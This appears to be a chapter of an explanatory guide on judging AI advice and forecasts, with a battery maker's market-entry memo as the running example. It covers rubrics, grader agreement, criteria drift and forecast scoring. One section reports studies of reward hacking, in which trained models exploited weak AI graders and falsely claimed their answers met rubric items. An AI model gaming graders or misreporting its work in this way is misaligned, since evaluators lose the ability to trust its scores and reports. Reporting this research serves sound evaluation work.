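AI can seem to have good judgment when an outcome decides which answer is right and poor judgment when people decide. The contrast is especially sharp for Opus 5.0, which was roughly level with the best human experts on four of the *TasteVal* problems but performed near chance on *TASTE*.

But the two tests differ in more than how they are scored. In *TasteVal*, a model can be wrong many times because it can learn from each experiment, whereas in *TASTE* it gives a single verdict with no feedback. *TasteVal* also tests how well a model solves a given problem, while *TASTE* tests how well it chooses which direction deserves the effort. Any of these differences could explain the gap. To isolate the effect of scoring, someone would have to carry out the *TASTE* proposals and score the models against the results as well as against the raters. That would mean running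 a great many research projects, half of them expected to disappoint.

Outcomes can show that an AI system is better than the experts, because they don't depend on what the experts believe. But this works only where results arrive quickly and somebody has chosen the right thing to measure. If the battery maker scored market-entry plans by first-year sales, it would favour plans that attract customers with discounts and lose them in the second year. Measuring agreement with experts can cover questions that have no measurable answer, such as which of two risks deserves more of the board's attention. A high score then means that the AI would give roughly the same advice as a good human adviser, which is useful to know if the alternative is to pay for one. Agreement is harder to interpret when the experts themselves disagree, a statistical problem that also arises in judging prose.

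Fable 5's 60% on *TASTE* is how often it sided with a group of researchers, not how often its recommendations are right. It can't be compared with the 70% break-even rate in the earlier example of the employer and the worker, which refers to tasks that succeed or fail. The other percentages above aren't success rates for advice either.

### Testing business advice

Some people doubt that research judgment can ever be measured this way. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* recounts a common argument among researchers that only time and real-world impact can show whether an idea was good, so AI graders and simulated research worlds will not be enough. Business strategy has the same slow feedback, but it has an advantage over research because thousands of firms face similar decisions and all of them keep accounts.

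A single firm can learn very little from its accounts about the quality of the advice it received. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations to enter a market work out 60% of the time and a poor adviser's 45% of the time. If a company starts with no idea which kind of adviser it has, one success should raise its estimate that the adviser is good from 50% to only 57%. Even this assumes the company can tell whether the recommendation worked out, but it will never see what would have happened if it had stayed out of the market.

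A randomised trial gets around the missing comparison by using many firms. Researchers give AI advice to a randomly chosen half and withhold it from the rest. They still can't see how any one firm would have done otherwise, but with enough firms, the two groups will be alike on average in their products, prices, staff and luck. If their average profits then differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the advice.

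Testing whether AI strategy advice helps can require a large trial. If 40% of firms succeed without AI advice and 50% succeed with it, a trial needs about 385 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Researchers are unlikely to recruit 770 battery makers that are all about to enter a foreign market. Trials of business advice are much easier to run among small firms that make frequent, modest decisions.

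In the best-known early test of AI business advice, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2023). The others received a standard business guide. Over five months, the mentor made no difference to average business performance. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15 to 20%, while those whose businesses had been struggling did close to 10% worse. The struggling owners had tended to ask for help with harder problems.

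GPT-4 is several generations old, so the size of these effects is out of date. The pattern may last longer because it depends on the people as much as the model. This kind of trial measures what happens when particular owners have access to an adviser, choose what to ask, and decide which suggestions to follow. It doesn't measure the quality of the advice itself. A suggestion that doesn't suit a shop may hurt an owner who follows it but not one who sees the problem and ignores it.

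Trials are also slow compared with the pace of AI progress. At the recent rate, a leading model's multiplier on *TasteVal* would have roughly tripled during the five-month Kenyan trial. By the time a company reads a trial's results, it will probably be using a different model.

A simple trial can also mislead when firms compete. If firms with AI advice take customers from firms without it, the trial will show a benefit even though the firms as a group have gained nothing. That benefit may vanish once everyone has the same adviser. If four rival battery makers ask the same model the same question, it could advise all of them to enter the same country, which may ruin them if the market has room for only one newcomer. An adviser that tends to tell everyone the same thing is therefore a business risk, even if its reasoning is good.

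Bias is easier to test for than correctness because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. The managers could ask for the memo again with "stay out" listed before "enter", or with the board's enthusiasm for expansion left out of the brief. If the recommendation changes, something other than the market influenced it. An unchanged recommendation rules out those two influences but doesn't make the advice any more certain.

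The evidence supports using the agent for some parts of the battery maker's decision more than others. Once the managers want to know whether customers in the new country will pay a certain price, designing a trial in one city looks like work that current models do well, because the question is given, the result is measurable and there is room to adjust. SnyderBench suggests that the agent may even propose a cleverer comparison than the company's own analysts would. Whether to choose this country, or to expand at all, is closer to the choices on which models have matched experts poorly or on which the experts had no common standard. The agent's recommendation on those questions is better treated as one more opinion, with no known success rate. The managers should also decide for themselves what sales figure in the city trial would justify going further, because choosing the measure of success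 is one of the things Mythos 5 did badly in METR's open-ended task.

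## Can acceptance criteria for judgment-heavy work be fixed in advance?

An acceptance criterion is a condition that a delegator writes down before the work starts and that the result must meet. A sales figure that the managers choose before running the city trial is one example. Before reading the memo, they can also write criteria for what it must contain and get right.

Writing criteria early guards against accepting work just because it reads well. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who scored AI answers on several criteria relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and merged the criteria into a few general impressions. Early criteria also make it harder to change the standard after seeing the result. A manager who already wants to enter a market may accept one source for a favourable claim but ask for three for an unfavourable one, without noticing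 the difference.

Scientists guard against the same temptation with preregistration. They publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, so they can't later pick whichever analysis gives the result they hoped for. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical evidence, does this in its plan for comparing AI graders with physicians, which fixes the sample and the analysis before any physician has graded anything. But a scientist who preregisters usually knows what to measure, while someone delegating a memo may not know what a good one looks like until they see one.

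### How a rubric works

A rubric is a list of separately scored criteria, and it also needs weights, a grader and a pass mark. Scale AI had 182 professionals write the questions and rubrics for *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI in law and finance. Their rules required each criterion to cover one thing, be either true or false, and include all the information a grader needs. Weights run from +10 for something essential to −10 for an error that ruins the answer.

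A short rubric for the battery maker's memo might look like this:

| Item | Weight | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends entering or staying out | +4 | Presence |
| States three risks | +3 | Presence |
| Gives the sales forecast as a range | +4 | Presence |
| Lists the patent databases and search terms | +5 | Presence |
| Five market figures, which a manager picks at random after delivery, match their sources | +8 | Substance |
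| The break-even price follows from the memo's cost figures | +6 | Substance |
| A patent lawyer who repeats three of the listed searches finds no relevant patent missing from the memo | +8 | Substance |
| Makes a claim that its own source contradicts | −10 | Substance |

The positive weights add up to 38. A memo that meets only the four presence items scores 16, or 42%, however poor its content. If the managers set the pass mark at 80%, a memo with everything right except the break-even price would score 84% and pass, even though the decision may depend on that price. The managers can prevent this by making some items compulsory.

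Benchmarks differ in how they handle such trade-offs. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 physician-written criteria, lets points on one item make up for points lost on another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of 30 criteria. The legal AI company Harvey has published more than 1,200 legal tasks with over 75,000 criteria, and an agent must meet all of a task's criteria to complete it. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task with 57 criteria, a memo on a fictional acquisition. An agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each criterion would complete that task about 32% of the time.

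Strict pass marks can therefore make good work look bad. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that the best model on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, met every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would get about the same result. Vals AI, which runs Harvey's benchmark separately, also publishes the share of individual criteria met. People delegating work need both this figure and the share of tasks that met every criterion, because a memo with one fault may be easy to repair but unsafe to use as it stands.

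The hardest part is writing items that test substance. An agent can satisfy the item "states three risks" by listing exchange rates, competition and regulation, which apply to any country. "States the three most serious risks" requires judgment, but two managers may mark the same memo differently, which would break *PRBench*'s rule that most readers should agree on the mark. The managers could instead name a risk they already worry about and require the memo to address it. Everyone could then agree on the mark, but the item would test only for risks the managers had already thought of. They commissioned the memo partly to learn about others.

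No item in the table covers whether the recommendation is right, so a reviewer can use the rubric to screen out careless memos but not to show that the advice is good.

### How benchmarks grade professional work

Instead of listing every quality in advance, evaluators can ask experts which of two pieces of work is better. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this for 44 occupations. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work that took an expert an average of seven hours to complete. Others in the same occupation then compared unlabelled AI and human deliverables, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons.

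Experts who compare two deliverables can consider qualities that nobody thought to list, but their comparison shows only which deliverable is better, not whether either is good enough. The delegator also needs a second deliverable, which they often don't have, and each expert's standard remains unwritten.

Newer versions rely on AI graders. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis' adaptation of GDPval has a panel of AI judges compare deliverables in pairs and converts the results into chess-style ratings. Artificial Analysis also has a benchmark called AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks. It uses rubrics to grade whether the agent completed the task, and pairwise comparisons to grade the quality of the analysis and presentation.

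Under the AA-Briefcase instructions, rubric graders judge citations by whether they are present, specific and well-formed. The graders never see the cited files, so they can't check whether a source supports the claim. They can still catch a wrong figure if the rubric includes the correct one. The battery maker has no such answer key, so someone has to open the sources. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced a version of Harvey's benchmark with 120 private tasks. That version now scores a task zero if the work contains any material fabrication.

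### How well graders agree

When most items are met, two graders will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than luck would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that physicians marked 77% of items as met and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two graders who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on 65% of cases. The physicians' kappa is therefore only about 0.36, assuming two graders per case.

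Another common measure, macro F1, averages how accurately a grader identifies met and unmet items, with 1 as a perfect score. The table compares agreement between experts with agreement between experts and AI graders. Figures are comparable only within a row.

| Work graded | Measure | Two experts | Expert and AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 44 occupations (2025) | Share of agreement | 71% | 66% |
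| PRBench, law and finance (2025) | Kappa | 0.589 | 0.605 |
| HealthBench, regraded in May 2026 | Macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| HealthBench, 52 cases regraded in November 2026 | Macro F1 | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |

The May figures come from *MeditronFO* (2026), which used the open model Gemma-4-31B as the grader. The November figures come from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. AI graders thus agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, sometimes slightly better or worse.

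That standard is lower than it sounds. In the main Japanese test, two physicians agreed with each other on 911 items with a macro F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512. After their disagreements were settled, the final answers matched one physician at 0.858 and the other at 0.898. The match is close partly because the final answers draw on the physicians' own marks. Even so, an AI grader that scores 0.75 against each physician could be well short of the answer they would reach together.

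Better-written items would remove only some of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in physicians' marks to some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% to the choice of criterion. The remaining 81.8% depends on the case or is random. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Context explained only about 3% of the variation, but a delegator can fix it. The battery maker's graders will find it easier to mark an item about acceptable losses if someone tells them how much the company can afford to lose.

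AI graders also have biases. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, cite research showing that AI graders are influenced by the length of an answer and the order of the options, and that they favour their own output. OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed less with experts when it assessed OpenAI's more capable models. *JHealthBench-L* therefore also reports a second grader's ranking whenever the main grader and the model under test come from the same developer.

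A more serious problem is that an AI grader's verdicts may depend little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept answers the same but reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria, so a careful grader should have reversed every verdict. The open models Gemma and LLaMA changed only 16.8% and 32.2% of their verdicts, respectively. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, and stronger graders may do better. The battery maker can easily run the same test by reversing a few items in its own rubric. Adding more AI graders would not replace this test because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns, they may all score fluent answers above accurate ones.

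### When the work is fitted to the rubric

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on tasks that have no single right answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the answers by training a small model on medical and science questions. An AI grader scored each answer against a rubric, and a panel of three stronger models checked the scores.

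With a weaker grader, the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly gained marks early in the medical training and 65% by the end. The grader had typically given credit when an answer met only half of a two-part item, merely implied the required content, or was only on the right topic. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

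A better grader did not fix the rubric itself. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when it judged answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something. A model can satisfy such items by adding material, some of which will be wrong. The researchers trained only once in each configuration and relied on AI judges for the comparison, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

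In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the required explanation. One remedy was to make the grader quote the supporting text. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignored a random part of each rubric at every training step, which raised the scores given by a stronger grader by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another.

A delegator who shows an agent the rubric may get a milder version of the same effect. In *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student project, an automated search for better instructions and tools raised the share of Harvey's criteria that a model met from 40% to 69%, without changing the model itself. The legal work may well have improved, but it is impossible to tell from the score how much of the gain came from suiting the grader. The managers can tell the agent that they will check figures against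 sources, but choose the five figures only after the memo arrives. Hiding the whole rubric would be worse, because the agent needs to be told what they want.

### Criteria drift

The main objection to fixing criteria in advance is that people often find out what they want by looking at results. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift". They watched nine people with experience building AI products write automatic checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5 picked out well-known names from tweets.

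Some participants added criteria after seeing kinds of failure they had not expected, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One participant gave bad marks to outputs they did not think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading.

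The study was small and its sessions were short, so the participants might have settled on criteria eventually. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the participants were adapting their standards to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs. Chopra and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 2026 among 12 practitioners scoring patient records, essays, products and CVs. The practitioners discovered criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete.

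People's scores can change even when their criteria don't, though. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was only about 0.59, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable. A single researcher's score would have to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to show a real change of mind. Yet the importance they gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable. People's priorities may therefore hold long enough to be worth writing down, even if their scores are noisy.

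### Why no list of criteria is complete

Economists studied this problem in contracts long before AI. Nobody can write a complete contract, one that states what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that instructions for AI are incomplete for much the same reasons. People can't foresee every situation, thinking through and drafting more terms takes time and effort, and some things that matter are impossible to describe clearly or to verify afterwards.

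Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that even a contract that looks complete has gaps. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can still do business on such terms because law and custom fill the gaps. Similarly, a consultant writing a market-entry memo knows not to pose as a customer to get a rival's price list, even if the client never mentions it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill gaps in this way. They were writing about the reward functions that developers use to train AI, but their argument also applies to rubrics, particularly those used in training.

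Leaving a contract incomplete can even be the better choice when both sides expect to learn something important later. They may agree to renegotiate then, or let a third party settle what the contract left open. The battery maker would therefore spend its effort on criteria whose failure would be expensive and leave others open until the managers have seen a draft. It would also decide in advance who may change the criteria and on what grounds.

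### Can the criteria change if every change is logged?

A natural compromise is to let the managers revise the rubric as long as they record each change and regrade earlier work. Teachers do something similar when they adjust a marking scheme partway through a set of papers and then re-mark the earlier ones. Chopra and colleagues built a prototype of their scoring tool that kept a version history and rescored every record after a change.

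Regrading works well for a teacher with 100 papers because a change made to help one paper also affects the other 99. The battery maker has only one memo, so if a manager relaxes the sourcing rule because the memo breaks it, regrading will only confirm that the memo now passes. The log will record what happened, but readers won't be able to tell from it whether the manager learned something or gave in.

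The managers can get a comparison by testing the rubric beforehand. They could have the agent write memos on two countries the company already knows well, revise the rubric as they read them, and freeze it before commissioning the real memo. This separates discovering the criteria from applying them, as when a scientist forms a hypothesis on one set of data and tests it on another. It takes a few extra runs and some reading time, and should reveal much of the drift in the criteria early.

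The real memo may still contain a fault that nobody expected. If it omits a ban on the company's battery chemistry, the managers should reject it whether or not the rubric mentions bans. But adding criteria late can be as biased as relaxing them late, since a manager who dislikes the advice can keep adding requirements until the memo fails. One safeguard is to have a colleague who hasn't seen the recommendation decide whether a proposed change makes sense, though the colleague will need to know what the criterion was for. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using AI models as graders, recommends recording the quality that each criterion is meant to capture and where the criterion falls short. Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" is reasonable if some errors won't matter for how the work will be used, but not if the only reason is that the output contained some.

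Regrading also has to distinguish a change in the criteria from noise in the scores. Zhang and colleagues did this by including the same idea in both rounds of rating. When they corrected for the change in its score, the apparent gains from tuning an AI system to the first round of ratings disappeared. The battery maker could similarly regrade one practice memo whenever it changes the rubric. It should use the same grader each time, because *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on specific criteria but stricter on general ones, so no single correction can make the two graders' scores comparable.

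## What makes a delegated forecast checkable?

The sales forecast is the part of the battery maker's memo best suited to a criterion fixed in advance, because the company's accounts will eventually show what it sold. Those figures will come too late to inform the decision, but the managers can write down on the first day how the company will judge the forecast.

### From a vague forecast to a question

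Suppose the memo predicts that first-year sales "will be strong". If the company then sells 12,000 battery packs, a manager who wanted to enter the market can call that strong, and one who opposed it can call it weak. Forecasters avoid such arguments by writing resolution criteria, the rule that settles what the answer is, from what source and on what date. The managers could ask instead, "Will the company sell at least 20,000 battery packs in the new country in 2028?" and attach these criteria:

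| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | Customers in the new country have received and paid for the packs. Stock held by distributors does not count. |
| Threshold | At least 20,000 packs, after subtracting returns |
| Source | The sales-by-country table in the company's audited accounts |
| Date | Deliveries from 1 January to 31 December 2028, settled on 30 April 2029 |
| Odd cases | If a recall interrupts sales, the count stands. If the accounts don't list the country, the auditor counts invoices. If the company hasn't entered by 1 January 2028, the question is void. |

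Two strangers with the accounts and this table should agree on whether the forecast came true. Excluding distributors' stock matters because a forecast can become a target. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. A sales team could reach 20,000 by shipping packs that no customer has ordered.

The source also has to exist when the forecast is due. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert tried to settle 100 forecasting questions by hand, and three had no valid answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two did not publish the figure needed. The managers can check now whether last year's accounts list sales by country.

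The agent can then answer with a probability, say 70%. Asking for probabilities at several thresholds, such as 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 packs, is useful because the managers can't judge from a single expected figure how surprised to be by a bad year.

### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast should miss three times in ten, so a single shortfall in sales does not show that the forecast was wrong. Forecasters therefore score probabilities over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the company reaches its threshold and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

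The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 90% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

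A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Some common measures are not strictly proper. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) advises against using it as the main measure.

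Even a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty if people settle the questions wrongly. A forecaster who says 95% and is right about that probability expects a score of 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. If loose criteria lead people to record the wrong answer to 10% of questions, at random, only 86% of these events are recorded as having happened. The expected score then rises to 0.86 × 0.05² + 0.14 × 0.95² ≈ 0.129, about what a forecaster who was only 85% sure would expect if every question were settled correctly. The 95% forecaster could improve the score to about 0.120 by claiming to be only 86% sure.

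The score also depends on which questions people ask. A forecaster who knows only that a kind of event happens 5% of the time can say 5% every time and score 0.0475, much better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. So the battery maker can't learn much from an agent's average Brier score unless it can compare that score with another forecaster's on the same questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

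A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but has said nothing about who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20%, so 10% was too low. The second forecaster is therefore less well calibrated, but their forecast is more useful.

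Statisticians call the missing quality "resolution", which has nothing to do with settling questions. It means how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, and "discrimination" is a less confusing name. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To compute them, an evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the share for all the questions together. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. For the conclave, the parts come out as follows:

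| Forecast | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five front-runners, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

Bosse and colleagues found the same pattern in AI forecasters. GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but it discriminated less well (0.067 against 0.076) and had a worse Brier score. If 40% of the battery maker's past launches succeeded, an agent could say 40% for every new country and be well calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't help the company choose between countries.

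### AI against the best human forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock called a small group of people with unusually accurate forecasting records "superforecasters". ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Harford reports these scores for autumn 2026: 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general models with no special tuning. Superforecasters therefore do much better than guesswork but are far from perfect.

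According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI system in July, from the company Cassi AI, was not significantly different in accuracy from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). It also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often require judgment about one-off events, while ForecastBench's other questions are about future values in published data series, which suits a system that can look up a lot of data quickly.

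The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different ones today, so the institute adjusts statistically for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

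The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the near-tie applies only to the best systems.

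Neither result proves that humans and AI are equally good, because a test can miss a real difference. But the two comparisons have different weaknesses and their results agree. On questions that have clear criteria and settle within months, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

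The battery maker should be cautious about applying this to its own sales. Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI system can match a crowd of human forecasters by looking up the crowd's estimate and copying it, so they propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd. The battery maker's agent would have no crowd estimate to copy, because nobody runs a prediction market on the company's sales. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) adds that tests built from mixed general questions leave out the data and tools that specialists use, so they may overstate how ready AI is for specialist forecasting.

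### Testing a forecaster on the past

Live tests take months, so developers often use backtests. They ask a model about past events and try to restrict it to information from before those events. A company choosing an agent may well see backtest results first, and these can overstate its accuracy in several ways.

In a backtest, the choice of question can reveal the answer. For example, someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. In a backtest run in 2025, a model could use the test date to rule out "yes", because the tester could not yet have confirmed it. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed little or no forecasting for this kind of reason. Testers can prevent this by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either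 answer by the test date.

Writing the questions afterwards from news reports creates a different bias, because news covers what happened more than what didn't. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

Search engines leak later information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results were full of US politics, although the date only became associated with US politics in 2021. Some pages carry the wrong date, and today's ranking methods may favour old pages that only later became important.

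A model's training data may also include events after the cutoff its developer states. GPT-4o normally denied knowing about anything after October 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month, though it could have guessed the date because newspapers had already discussed a visit. Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably date what they have learned. Even if no outcome leaks, a model trained closer to the test dates has an advantage, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, because it is more familiar with recent news and can search for more relevant things.

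A high score can also come from one lucky bet. Many questions about US politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A system that treated one candidate's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of scoring very well on all of them, while an honest forecaster had to average over both results. If a developer tests many systems on a single period, the top-scoring system may just have made the right bet. Testing from several starting dates helps, because a different event will affect many of the answers in each period.

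The battery maker can backtest a model on its unpublished sales from past launches, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. The test would still be imperfect, since the model may know about a later recession or subsidy that affected those launches.

### Can AI write and settle the questions?

Writing good criteria takes time, but AI can now do much of it. Bosse and colleagues, who work at FutureSearch, gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts as starting points. The agents drafted 14,073 questions with criteria for each. Other agents then rejected questions that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle, and a further program removed duplicates, leaving 1,499. Three months later, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro settled each question by searching the web, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties.

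An expert's check of 100 questions suggested that about 96% were sound. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically had to cancel about 8%. Human forecasters judged a separate sample of 149 more harshly than the expert did, accepting 75.2%, calling 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8.1% as flawed.

The AI system settled about 95% of the questions correctly, with a plausible range for the error rate of 1.6% to 9.8%. Even a 5% error rate matters for confident forecasts, because it would worsen the expected score of the well-calibrated 95% forecaster from 0.0475 to 0.088. Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help, but that time is worth spending on the few forecasts that a company uses to make a large decision.

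Many of the hard cases required the agents to establish that something had not happened. A lack of search results is good evidence that the United States has not attacked Greenland, because everyone would have heard about it. But the Gemini agents took a lack of search results as evidence that the US Treasury had not added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, and so got that question wrong. For the battery maker, the safest criteria therefore point to a specific table that somebody must publish whatever the outcome.

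### What can the managers test before the outcome?

Long before 2029, the managers can test whether the agent's probabilities fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), uses ten rules of probability for this. Four of them, applied to the sales forecast, look like this:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100%. | If reaching 20,000 packs has a 70% chance, falling short has 30%. |
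| If one event implies another, it can't be more likely. | Selling 30,000 packs can't be more likely than selling 20,000. |
| The chance of two events is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. | If a tariff cut has a 50% chance, and sales then reach 20,000 with an 80% chance, both happen with a 40% chance. |
| An overall probability is the weighted average over the possible cases. | With a 50% chance of a tariff cut, an 80% chance of 20,000 packs after a cut and 40% without one, the overall chance is 60%. |

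An agent that had given the last set of answers and also an overall chance of 70% would have contradicted itself. The managers should ask each question in a fresh session, as the researchers did, so the agent can't adjust one answer to fit another.

The paper measures a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. If a forecaster gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, a trader could sell it two 60-cent tickets, one paying $1 if the event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.20, pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents either way. The actual measure uses a more complex market that penalises contradictions more heavily near 0% and 100%. It also allows for small contradictions, since a model may answer 48% one time and 50% the next.

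Among the 2024 models that the researchers tested, the more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules and weak for others. The researchers then built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules they had optimised for but not on the others, and its forecasts got no more accurate. Consistency is therefore most informative when nobody has trained the agent to pass the test. An agent can also be perfectly consistent and wrong if all its answers follow from the same mistaken belief about customers.

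Short-term indicator questions let the managers check forecasts against real outcomes sooner. They could ask whether at least 15 retailers will agree to stock the packs by the end of March 2028. They should also ask for two estimates of the chance of reaching 20,000 packs, one if the retailers sign and one if they don't. The indicator is informative if the estimates are far apart, such as 85% and 40%, but hardly worth tracking if they are close, such as 72% and 68%. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when three to five smaller questions were researched first. This suggests smaller questions can help with a larger one, though it doesn't show that an agent who forecasts the retailers' decisions correctly will also forecast sales correctly.

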